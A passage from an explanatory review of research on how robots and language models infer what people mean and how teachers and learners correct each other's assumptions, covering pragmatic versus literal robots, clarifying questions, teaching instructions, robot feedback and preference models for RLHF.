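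Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way, by treating each message as an action and the user's unstated goal as θ. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models without further training. Its program, REVOIR, lists what the user might mean and estimates the probability of each meaning. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and asks one only if the expected improvement outweighs the bother to the user. Suppose the most likely reading of a request has a probability of 0.6, the right result is worth 1, and asking a question reduces that value by 0.1. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 and asking first is worth 0.9. But if the user can correct a wrong result, and doing so also reduces its value by only 0.1, acting immediately is worth 0.6 + 0.4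 × 0.9 = 0.96, so the program shouldn't ask.

In a test on household tasks, with language models simulating the users, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the users' preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent, although it asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made REVOIR's model of the user different from the simulated users, so its success didn't depend on a perfect model, but real people may differ from both the model and the simulated users.

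*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who play many rounds and have to develop their own signals, while what the human wants keeps changing. It presents efficient procedures that, over time, earn the pair at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn. It also proves that no efficient procedure can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. The guarantee requires the human to follow a procedure too, which real users are unlikely to do.

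### When the person isn't teaching

Milli and Dragan asked what happens when a pragmatic robot is wrong about the person. In their example, the robot tries to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed by watching where someone walks. If it assumes the person is a perfect teacher, who would always take the grass if it were allowed, then seeing them on the pavement convinces it that the grass is forbidden. But someone who is merely walking takes the pavement half the time even when the grass is allowed, and in those cases the robot becomes certain of something false.

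A literal robot that saw the person on the pavement would also favour "forbidden", but would give it a probability of only 2/3. If it later saw the person on the grass, it would switch to "allowed". The pragmatic robot could not, because it has given "allowed" a probability of zero. But the literal robot stays unsure even when the person is a perfect teacher, whose choice of the pavement proves that grass is forbidden.

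We can compare these mistakes by squaring the probability that the robot gives to the wrong answer, so that confident mistakes count for more. When grass is allowed, a literal robot watching an ordinary walker scores 0 half the time and (2/3)² the other half, an average of 2/9. When grass is forbidden, it scores (1/3)² = 1/9. If both cases are equally common, the overall average is 1/6, or 0.167. The other pairs work out as follows, with lower scores being better:

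| | The person is teaching | The person is merely walking |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 0 | 0.250 |
| Literal robot | 0.056 | 0.167 |

Milli and Dragan proved that the four pairs come in this order, apart from possible ties, in every game where the human and the robot receive the same payoff. Call the ordinary human H₀ and the teaching human H₁. The literal robot R₀ is the best possible partner for H₀, and the pragmatic robot R₁ is the best possible partner for H₁. U is the payoff for a pair. The proof takes three lines:

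- U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best partner for H₁.
- U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ is trying to help R₀ and, by assumption, does at least as well with it as H₀ does.
- U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best partner for H₀.

A robot that mistakes an ordinary person for a teacher therefore never does better than one that mistakes a teacher for an ordinary person. Milli and Dragan conclude that a literal robot may be safer when nobody knows which kind of person it will meet.

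However, the theorem compares robots dealing with different people. A literal robot with a teacher does well partly because the teacher provides better evidence. To choose between the robots, a designer also needs to know what share of people are teaching. In the grass example, the pragmatic robot scores 0.056 better than the literal one with teachers and 0.083 worse with walkers, so it does better overall if more than 60 per cent of people are teaching.

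### Testing both robots on people's demonstrations

Milli and Dragan then gave both robots the paths from the coloured-tile experiment, for which the researchers had recruited 60 people. Each robot had to pick the right reward function out of eight. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were only collecting points than the literal robot did with people who were showing.

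Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better with the people who were showing, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic robot should have had a clear advantage because it used a model of showing that researchers had fitted to these same demonstrations. When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulations of that model, the pragmatic robot did do better.

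They suspected that people differ in how pedagogic they are. When they fitted their models to each person separately, 30 per cent were best described as simply doing the task. In a simulated group with that share, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. They also tried a model in which each person switches between showing and simply doing the task from one move to the next. An even mixture of the two best fitted the group as a whole, and with that mixture the pragmatic robot still got 97 per cent right. When each simulated person had the mixture that best fitted a real one, the pragmatic robot's accuracy again fell to 90 per cent.

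This explains only part of the result, because a pragmatic robot with 90 per cent accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that people must also depart from the model in ways the study had not identified, and that the literal robot copes better with those departures too. The evidence comes from one task and a small group of people, and the pragmatic robot might have done better with a different model of showing.

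### Why better predictions can lead to worse inferences

Because people may be partly pedagogic, Milli and Dragan considered a robot that estimates how pedagogic each person is. They tested the idea by giving the pragmatic robot the mixed model, which treats people as partly pedagogic. This model predicted people's moves far better than either of the original two, but it did not improve the robot's estimates of the reward function.

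They explain this with a small example, retold here with drinks. In nine observations, people who want tea take a teapot twice and a mug once, and people who want coffee take a mug twice and a coffee press four times. Two models give the same probabilities for tea drinkers. In Model 1, coffee drinkers take a mug one time in three, which matches the observations. In Model 2, they take a mug two times in three, which makes the observed choices a quarter as probable as they are under Model 1.

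Suppose a robot that considers tea and coffee equally likely has to infer which one each person wants. If someone takes a teapot or a press, the robot can tell under either model. If someone takes a mug, model 1 gives coffee a probability of 1/2 and model 2 gives it 2/3. Two of the three people who took mugs wanted coffee, so model 2 leads to better inferences even though it is the worse model of behaviour.

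Model 2 succeeds here because its error cancels out an error in the robot's prior. The prior was even, but six of the nine people wanted coffee. With a prior of 2/3 for coffee, model 1 would have given the same answer as model 2. In the coloured-tile experiment the robot's prior was correct, since people crossed the grid once under each reward function. But a model can also predict most moves well and still be wrong about the few that reveal which colours are safe. Testing a model of teachers only on how well it predicts them could miss those errors.

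### A robot that people can't correct

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a literal robot can leave people with no way to get what they want. In their example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, with the human going first. One possible shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top.

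Someone who wants the first shape has to put a block at the side. Someone who wants the second can start at the side or on top, so a literal robot gives the side a probability of 1/2. These are the same likelihoods as for the pavement in the grass example. If the robot's prior for the first shape is b, a block at the side raises it to 2b/(1 + b). With a prior of 0.2, the result is 1/3. The second shape is still more likely, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. Starting on top would rule out the first shape entirely. If b is below 1/3, a human who wants the first shape therefore cannot get it from this robot.

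A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have started with a block on top, because that choice would be unambiguous. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean the first shape, so the human can now get either shape without extra effort. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this reasoning makes the robot easier to control even if its model of people is inaccurate.

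Their argument doesn't contradict the theorem. Suppose one person in five wants the first shape, and nobody considers how the robot will interpret them. The literal robot completes the right shape for the 80 per cent of people who want the second. The pragmatic robot does so for everyone who wants the first shape but only half of those who want the second, or 60 per cent in total. The pragmatic robot's advantage is that a person who is unhappy with the result can get the right one by learning which block to place first. The paper contains only theory and simulations, so it doesn't show how quickly people would learn this.

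### Learning how much to read into an instruction

In theory, a robot can do better than a purely literal or purely pragmatic one by estimating how likely people are to teach. In the grass example, if 60 per cent of people are teaching, the literal and pragmatic robots both score 0.1 on average. A robot that uses this percentage would give "allowed" a probability of 1/6 after seeing someone on the pavement, which would improve its average score to 0.083. It could do better still by learning which people teach.

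*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models adapt to individual people in a similar way. The models followed building instructions from two speakers, Pia and Lisa. Both sometimes left out the colour or number of blocks, and the natural assumption was that the missing detail matched the previous structure. This assumption was always right for Pia but wrong for eight of Lisa's 12 incomplete instructions, although the details Lisa did give were reliable. After each attempt, the models saw the structure the speaker had wanted.

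In the first experiment, the models rated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 4. When instructions were incomplete, GPT-5.1 was 0.6 points less confident with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.28 points less confident, and Claude Opus 4.5 was only 0.1 points less confident. All three stayed confident about complete instructions from either speaker.

In the second experiment, the models could ask a question before building. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and each question lost 5. Making the natural assumption about Lisa's incomplete instructions would lose 3.3 points on average, while asking would earn 5. With Pia, asking wasted points. A model that had learned the difference between them would therefore have questioned only Lisa. GPT-5.1, whose confidence had changed the most, rarely questioned either. Gemini asked each about 12 questions per 20 instructions,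 and Claude asked Pia 8.5 and Lisa 9.5.

People adapted more than the models did. In a version where questions carried no penalty but nobody answered them, the 40 participants who asked any questions did so for 37 per cent of Lisa's instructions and 28 per cent of Pia's. Confidence ratings suggest that at least two of the models had detected that Lisa's omissions were less reliable than Pia's, but they didn't use this when deciding whether to ask.

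## Machine learners that correct their teacher's assumptions

A pragmatic learner tries to learn more from the examples its teacher chooses. Designers can also improve the teacher's model of the learner, so that the teacher chooses better examples. They can tell people how to teach a particular program, or build programs that show what they have learned and correct their teachers' beliefs about them.

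### Telling people how to teach

Cakmak and Thomaz (2010), in *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, asked 24 people to teach a humanoid robot called Simon what a "house" was. Each example was a pair of paper shapes, one above the other, which varied in colour, shape and size. A house was any pair with a pink triangle above a square. The teachers could also test Simon by asking it whether a pair was a house.

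Three of the six features matter here, so the best lesson has five examples by Goldman and Kearns's formula. After seeing one house, Simon has 64 possible rules left, since each of its six features may or may not be required. A second house that differs in every irrelevant feature reduces these to 8. The teacher then changes one relevant feature of a house, such as by making the triangle orange, and says that the result is not a house. The teacher does this once for each of the three relevant features, and each example halves the number of rules until only the right one is left.

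Nearly everyone began with a house, but only two people ever changed all the irrelevant features at once. Only about a third of the non-house examples were as informative as possible. Six people taught the rule exactly, using about 11 examples on average. Another eight stopped while Simon still had several possible rules, although it could already classify every pair correctly by a majority vote among them.

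In a second experiment, 20 people taught a simulated Simon the house and then an "ice cream", a circle above a yellow triangle. Before they taught the ice cream, the researchers asked ten of them to use as few examples and questions as they could, and explained the five-example method to the other ten. Only one of the ten who were given the method taught the ice cream in five examples. Most changed the irrelevant features as instructed, but went wrong with the examples that were not ice creams. They might show a pink triangle at the bottom and then a green one, which only shows again that the colour matters.

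The instructions still made teaching faster. Among people who got Simon to classify everything correctly, those who knew the method took about three steps, including questions, while the others took about seven. Each step took longer for those who knew the method, 18 seconds instead of 11, but the researchers estimate that the total time fell from about 80 seconds to 56.

Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, tested similar instructions on 160 people, who taught a program to recognise types of cartoon face, such as an angry one. Of the 80 people without instructions, 17 taught the rule exactly, compared with 41 of the 80 who had step-by-step instructions. After as many examples as the best possible lesson would need, the program classified 39 per cent of faces correctly when its teacher had no instructions and 82 per cent when its teacher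 had them. It answered "not sure" for the rest, because the rules it had not yet ruled out disagreed about them.

Only 17 of the people with instructions gave a perfect lesson, yet 57 said they had no problems, so at least 40 gave an imperfect lesson without reporting any difficulty. Those who reported trouble following the steps mostly found it hard to remember the original face or which features they had already changed. An interface that displayed earlier examples might help.

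Exact steps like these exist only for certain kinds of rule. For other cases, Cakmak and Thomaz tried looser advice. They told people to vary the examples that fit the concept as much as possible and to choose other examples that almost fit. This helped people teach the faces, but less than the exact steps did, and some complained that they did not know when to stop. In another test, people taught programs to recognise the Greek letter alpha drawn with a mouse, and the 20 who got the advice ended up with more accurate programs than the 20 who did not.

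A third test of this advice used photographs of polar bears and other animals. The instructions explained that the program compared only the colours in each picture. People given the advice chose more animals standing in snow, which were good near misses for this program. They also chose one panda picture more often, although its colours were not close to those of the polar bear pictures. They followed the advice, but partly judged similarity as a person would. This looks like the belief projection that Yang and colleagues found in people predicting a program's answers.

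Cakmak and Thomaz chose not to explain in detail how their programs learned, because it would have taken too long and people would still have had to work out the best lesson themselves. The results therefore show that people can follow instructions written for a particular learner, but not that they understood the learner any better. They also don't show that the other teachers had no model of the learner. Many of them changed one feature of the face at a time, which would suit a human learner who struggles to track several changes at once.

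### Showing what the learner expects

Instructions written in advance cannot tell a teacher what a learner currently knows. Sixteen of the 80 people who taught faces without instructions found out what the program knew by testing it and giving it examples it was uncertain about, but the tests took time. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* describes a robot that gives similar information without interrupting the lesson. When the teacher picks up an object to sort, the robot looks at the bin where it predicts the object will go.

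To choose a bin, the robot calculates:

P(bin) = the sum, over every reward function θ, of P(bin | θ) × the robot's belief in θ

The robot turns towards the most probable bin, and turns faster the higher that probability is. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.7 to "objects go in the closest bin" and 0.3 to "objects go in the bin of the same shape", and its model of the teacher allows for no mistakes. If the teacher picks up a round object that is closest to the square bin, the robot turns to the square bin at 70 per cent of its top speed. A teacher who is sorting by shape can see immediately that the robot gives the wrong rule a higher probability. If a square object is in the same place, both rules select the square bin, so the robot's choice of bin does not show which rule it gives the higher probability.

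The study first tested the idea on simulated teachers who knew how the robot updated its beliefs but were unsure what it believed at the start or which features it considered. They greatly overestimated what the robot had learned unless they received feedback, which made their estimates accurate in most cases. But feedback improved the teaching only when the robot had started with the wrong beliefs. In the other cases, the robot ignored a feature or learned a separate rule for each bin, so no examples could have taught it the task, and feedback could only help the teacher realise this and stop.

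The results were similar when 87 people taught a virtual learner online. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the closest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. When the learner started with a strong belief that everything went in the closest bin, feedback improved its performance and led teachers to show it more objects from the outer ring. When the learner started with no preference, feedback didn't affect its performance, but it did help people judge more accurately what the learner knew.

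When the learner could not take shape into account, feedback made its performance worse. The robot's predictions showed people that it was getting the outer ring wrong but not why, and they kept giving it more examples until they realised that it could not learn the rule. The lesson took longer, but people ended it with a more accurate idea of how little the robot knew about the outer ring.

Everyone first taught without feedback, so some of the improvement could come from practice. But practice alone would not easily explain why performance improved with only one kind of learner.

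In the online version, the learner moved to its chosen bin and stated its prediction. A real robot that used only its gaze was harder to understand. Of 17 students who taught it, nine worked out that it was looking at the bin where it predicted the object would go. The others thought it was checking where the object had come from or acknowledging the lesson, since looking at the bin in front of it resembled a nod. The robot learned more with feedback from the nine who understood, but not from the other eight. Hardly anyone noticed that the speed of its head movements varied.

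### Comparing the teacher's intention with the result

A robot's prediction shows what it has learned, but the teacher still has to work out how it learned that from the last example. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) asked teachers to state what they were trying to teach, so that a program could compare this with what the robot learned.

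Their participants taught a virtual robot the concepts it needed for a puzzle like sudoku, played with tokens of different colours, shapes and sizes. In each round, the teacher placed three tokens and described the intended lesson in up to ten words. The robot ignored the words. It learned "blue" from three blue tokens, for example, and "unique colours" from three tokens of different colours. A language model, ChatGPT 4 Turbo, matched the teacher's description to a list of possible concepts, and the mismatch score for the round was:

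mismatch = 1 − (the number of learned concepts that the teacher intended ÷ the number of concepts learned)

If the robot learned nothing, the score was 1. A separate "supervisor" on the screen gave feedback based on the average over all rounds so far, to keep people from thinking the robot could read their descriptions.

In one of the paper's examples, a teacher wants to convey "different shapes and colors" and places a blue circle, a red circle and a yellow square. There are three colours but only two shapes, so the robot learns only "unique colours". Richter and colleagues give this a mismatch of 0.5, but their formula gives 1 − 1/1 = 0, because the robot learned one concept and the teacher intended it. Dividing by the two concepts the teacher intended gives 0.5. This matters because a score that divides by the number of concepts learned is not affected by an intended concept the robot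 missed, as long as the robot learned another intended concept.

The study had three groups of 50 people. Each person taught the robot for up to 25 rounds and saw it attempt the puzzle every five rounds. People who got feedback based on the mismatch score taught the robot 80.9 per cent of the concepts on average, compared with 73.4 per cent for people who were told only whether the robot had learned something in the last round, and 68.3 per cent for people who got no feedback from the supervisor.

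The mismatch score had a fairly clear advantage over no feedback, but its advantage over simpler feedback only just reached statistical significance in a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction only. The more usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10. The mismatch score was also more detailed than the simpler feedback, and that detail might have helped even if the score had nothing to do with intentions.

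Teachers who got the mismatch score did not report understanding the robot any better than the other teachers did. Asked whether they had a correct idea of how it learned, they gave an average of 2.06 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.24 for the group with simpler feedback and 2.28 for the group with none. They rated their understanding of the score itself at only 1.78. All three groups were very frustrated, averaging above 4.2.

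Richter and colleagues suggest that the score may have helped by not rewarding accidents. Suppose a teacher wants to teach "large" and places three small tokens, and the robot learns "small". Simpler feedback would report success, which could encourage the teacher to keep a mistaken idea of how the robot learns, whereas the mismatch score would be 1. People could therefore abandon a failing method even if they didn't know why it failed.

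### Modelling what the teacher thinks the learner knows

In that study, teachers had to write down what they meant. A learner can also try to infer what its teacher believes about it. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) gave a program a *second-order theory of mind*, a model of what someone else thinks the program believes.

People taught the program to sort cards that differed in colour, shape, number and fill, using a rule based on one of these properties. Under a colour rule, for instance, red cards might go in the first bin, blue in the second and green in either. If a teacher puts only red diamonds in the first bin, the rule could be about either colour or shape. Putting red cards of all three shapes there lets the program rule out shape, because every shape rule would keep one of the three out of that bin. A teacher who knows that the rule is about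 colour can easily overlook the need for those cards.

The program keeps several models of its teacher. In some, the teacher favours cards that resemble the rule, or expects the program to comment on the rule being taught. The program gives more weight to the models that best predict the teacher's cards, and uses them to estimate what the teacher thinks the program knows. It usually makes one statement about something it is unsure of, such as "I think the Class is Shape." If it estimates that the teacher is wrong enough about what it believes, it adds a second kind of statement. It might acknowledge that the teacher seems to want it to know that shape matters, then point out that fill is still possible.

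Callaghan and colleagues analysed data from 30 people who each taught three versions of the program. One worked as described. The other two each made two ordinary statements, one version at the times when the first would have commented on the teacher's beliefs and the other at random times. The researchers measured how much the program could learn from each card, compared with the best card available.

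People chose more informative cards after the program commented on their beliefs than after it made two ordinary statements. Timing also mattered. Even after a single ordinary statement, people chose better cards with either of the first two versions than with the one that spoke at random times. For the random version, though, the researchers had to leave out early rounds, when informative cards were easier to find.

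The better cards made little difference to the lesson as a whole. People took no less time, and there was only weak evidence that they needed fewer cards. They rated the program's feedback as more useful when the program modelled their beliefs (3.62 on average, compared with 3.14 for each of the other versions), but they were no more confident that it was learning. Many said they could not tell the versions apart or found them equally easy to teach. The task was simple enough that people often found a good method whichever version they had.

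A teacher's beliefs about a learner can also be wrong because someone else has taught it in the meantime. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) calls this drift and measures it in bits. Suppose one family member's lesson rules out three-quarters of the places where a household robot thinks a cup might belong. Another family member who missed that lesson still thinks the robot is considering four times as many places as it is, so that person's model of the robot is 2 bits out of date.

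The robot can reduce drift by showing the teacher two arrangements and saying which it believes is better. It can choose a pair that summarises its average belief, or one that corrects as much of the teacher's error as possible. In one of the paper's examples, a correction removes all 2 bits of drift, while a summary removes only 0.68.

Mirenzi and Admoni had 101 people teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Each person took turns with a simulated teacher whose lessons they could not see. The robot's final beliefs were closer to the truth when it gave corrections than when it gave summaries or said nothing, but the differences were small, at 0.24 and 0.30 standard deviations. During people's own turns, the robot made more progress with corrections than with silence, but not clearly more than with summaries. The method assumes that people update their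 beliefs about the robot as a Bayesian learner would, but they may take in much less from a pair of pictures.

### Teaching people how to compare

When people train a language model by choosing the better of two answers, a program infers a reward function from their choices. This method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), requires a model of how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could get people to choose as that model predicts, without changing what those people want.

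They considered three models of how someone compares two short stretches of behaviour:

- *Partial return* adds up the rewards within each stretch.
- *Regret* measures how far the decisions in each stretch fall short of the best possible ones.
- *Change in expected return* adds the rewards in the stretch to the value of the final position, then subtracts the value of the starting position.

Each model scores both stretches, and the regret model uses negative regret as its score. The softmax rule with β = 1 then turns the two scores into the probability of preferring each stretch.

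In their main task, a vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose it starts five moves from the goal, so the best it can score is 50 − 5 = 45. On one path, it makes three moves straight towards the goal, which earns −3 and leaves it in a position worth 48. On the other, it makes three moves that collect a coin but leave it six moves from the goal, which earns −2 and leaves it in a position worth 44. Under partial return, the coin path is better by 1 point, and a person would choose it with a probability of 0.73. Under regret, a person would choose the direct path with a probability of 0.95, because it can still lead to 45 points, 3 more than the coin path. If a person chose the direct path for this reason, a program that assumed partial return would misinterpret the choice.

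Change in expected return agrees with regret here, but the two can differ when outcomes depend on chance. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has usually made a poor decision, which counts as regret, but ends up better off than expected.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first showed people each path's partial return or regret while they were choosing. This moved their choices towards the corresponding model, but designers could not normally do this because they would need to know the reward function already. The researchers then taught people to calculate one of the two quantities themselves. This also had a clear effect on their choices, with ten people in each group. The reward functions that a program learned from these choices improved with the regret model but not with partial return, under which some reward functions are hard to tell apart.

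The training worked less well when people had to apply it to a different game. People trained in partial return still followed it more closely than an untrained group, but people trained in regret did not follow regret more closely. The regret group reported more difficulty staying focused, so they may have been tired. They also had less room to improve, because untrained people's choices already fitted regret fairly well.

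Changing the question was easier but had small effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people significantly towards partial return. Asking which path showed better decision-making did not move them significantly towards regret. When the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to think about change in expected return, but this significantly increased agreement with regret instead.

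All these experiments used simple games, and most had only nine or ten people per group. The three models mostly agree when people compare single answers from a language model, because there is no later behaviour to take into account. Their differences would matter more when people judge a program that works through a long task, where a promising start and a good result so far can be different.

### Changing the teacher or changing the learner

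Teachers have to work harder when a machine corrects their assumptions. People spent longer on each example when they followed the best method for teaching Simon, and learning to calculate regret may have tired them. Teachers can also misunderstand feedback, as they did with the robot's gaze and the mismatch score. If a robot appears to nod after each example, people may even believe it has learned something when it has not, as can happen with robots whose behaviour is scripted. Dallas and colleagues add that when people can correct a robot in many ways, they may not notice that none of the corrections has any lasting effect.

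Changing the learner avoids some of these problems. TAMER and COACH, for instance, are designed to suit how people already give feedback. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people videos of two robots learning by trial and error and asked how they would help, to find out what else people might want to do. They did not let participants intervene, because people who teach a real robot soon start adapting to its limitations.

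Some people suggested rewards and demonstrations, but others wanted to suggest a specific correction, give the robot a map, tell it what an object was for or deliberately leave it alone. A program that accepts only rewards cannot tell most of these apart. Hilpert and colleagues argue that designers should build learners around this variety instead of treating it as noise. But the study recorded only what people said they would do. No robot learned from their suggestions, so the study does not show that a robot built this way would learn better.

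People also don't always teach well enough for designers to build a learner around their habits. If someone never shows that a house needs a pink top, the program has to guess or ask. A pragmatic learner might infer the missing information from the examples the teacher did choose, but it can go badly wrong if the teacher didn't choose them the way it assumes. Instructing teachers could make that assumption more accurate. Each type of learner would need its own instructions, but Cakmak and Thomaz point out that designers would have to write them only once, since the same advice works for any concept of the same kind.

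They also suggest dividing the work between teacher and learner. The teacher would give two examples that fit the concept but differ in every irrelevant feature, which most people managed once they had instructions. The learner would then change one feature at a time and ask whether the result still fits. Simon could learn what a house is this way in the same five steps, and the program rather than the person would keep track of which features they had already covered.
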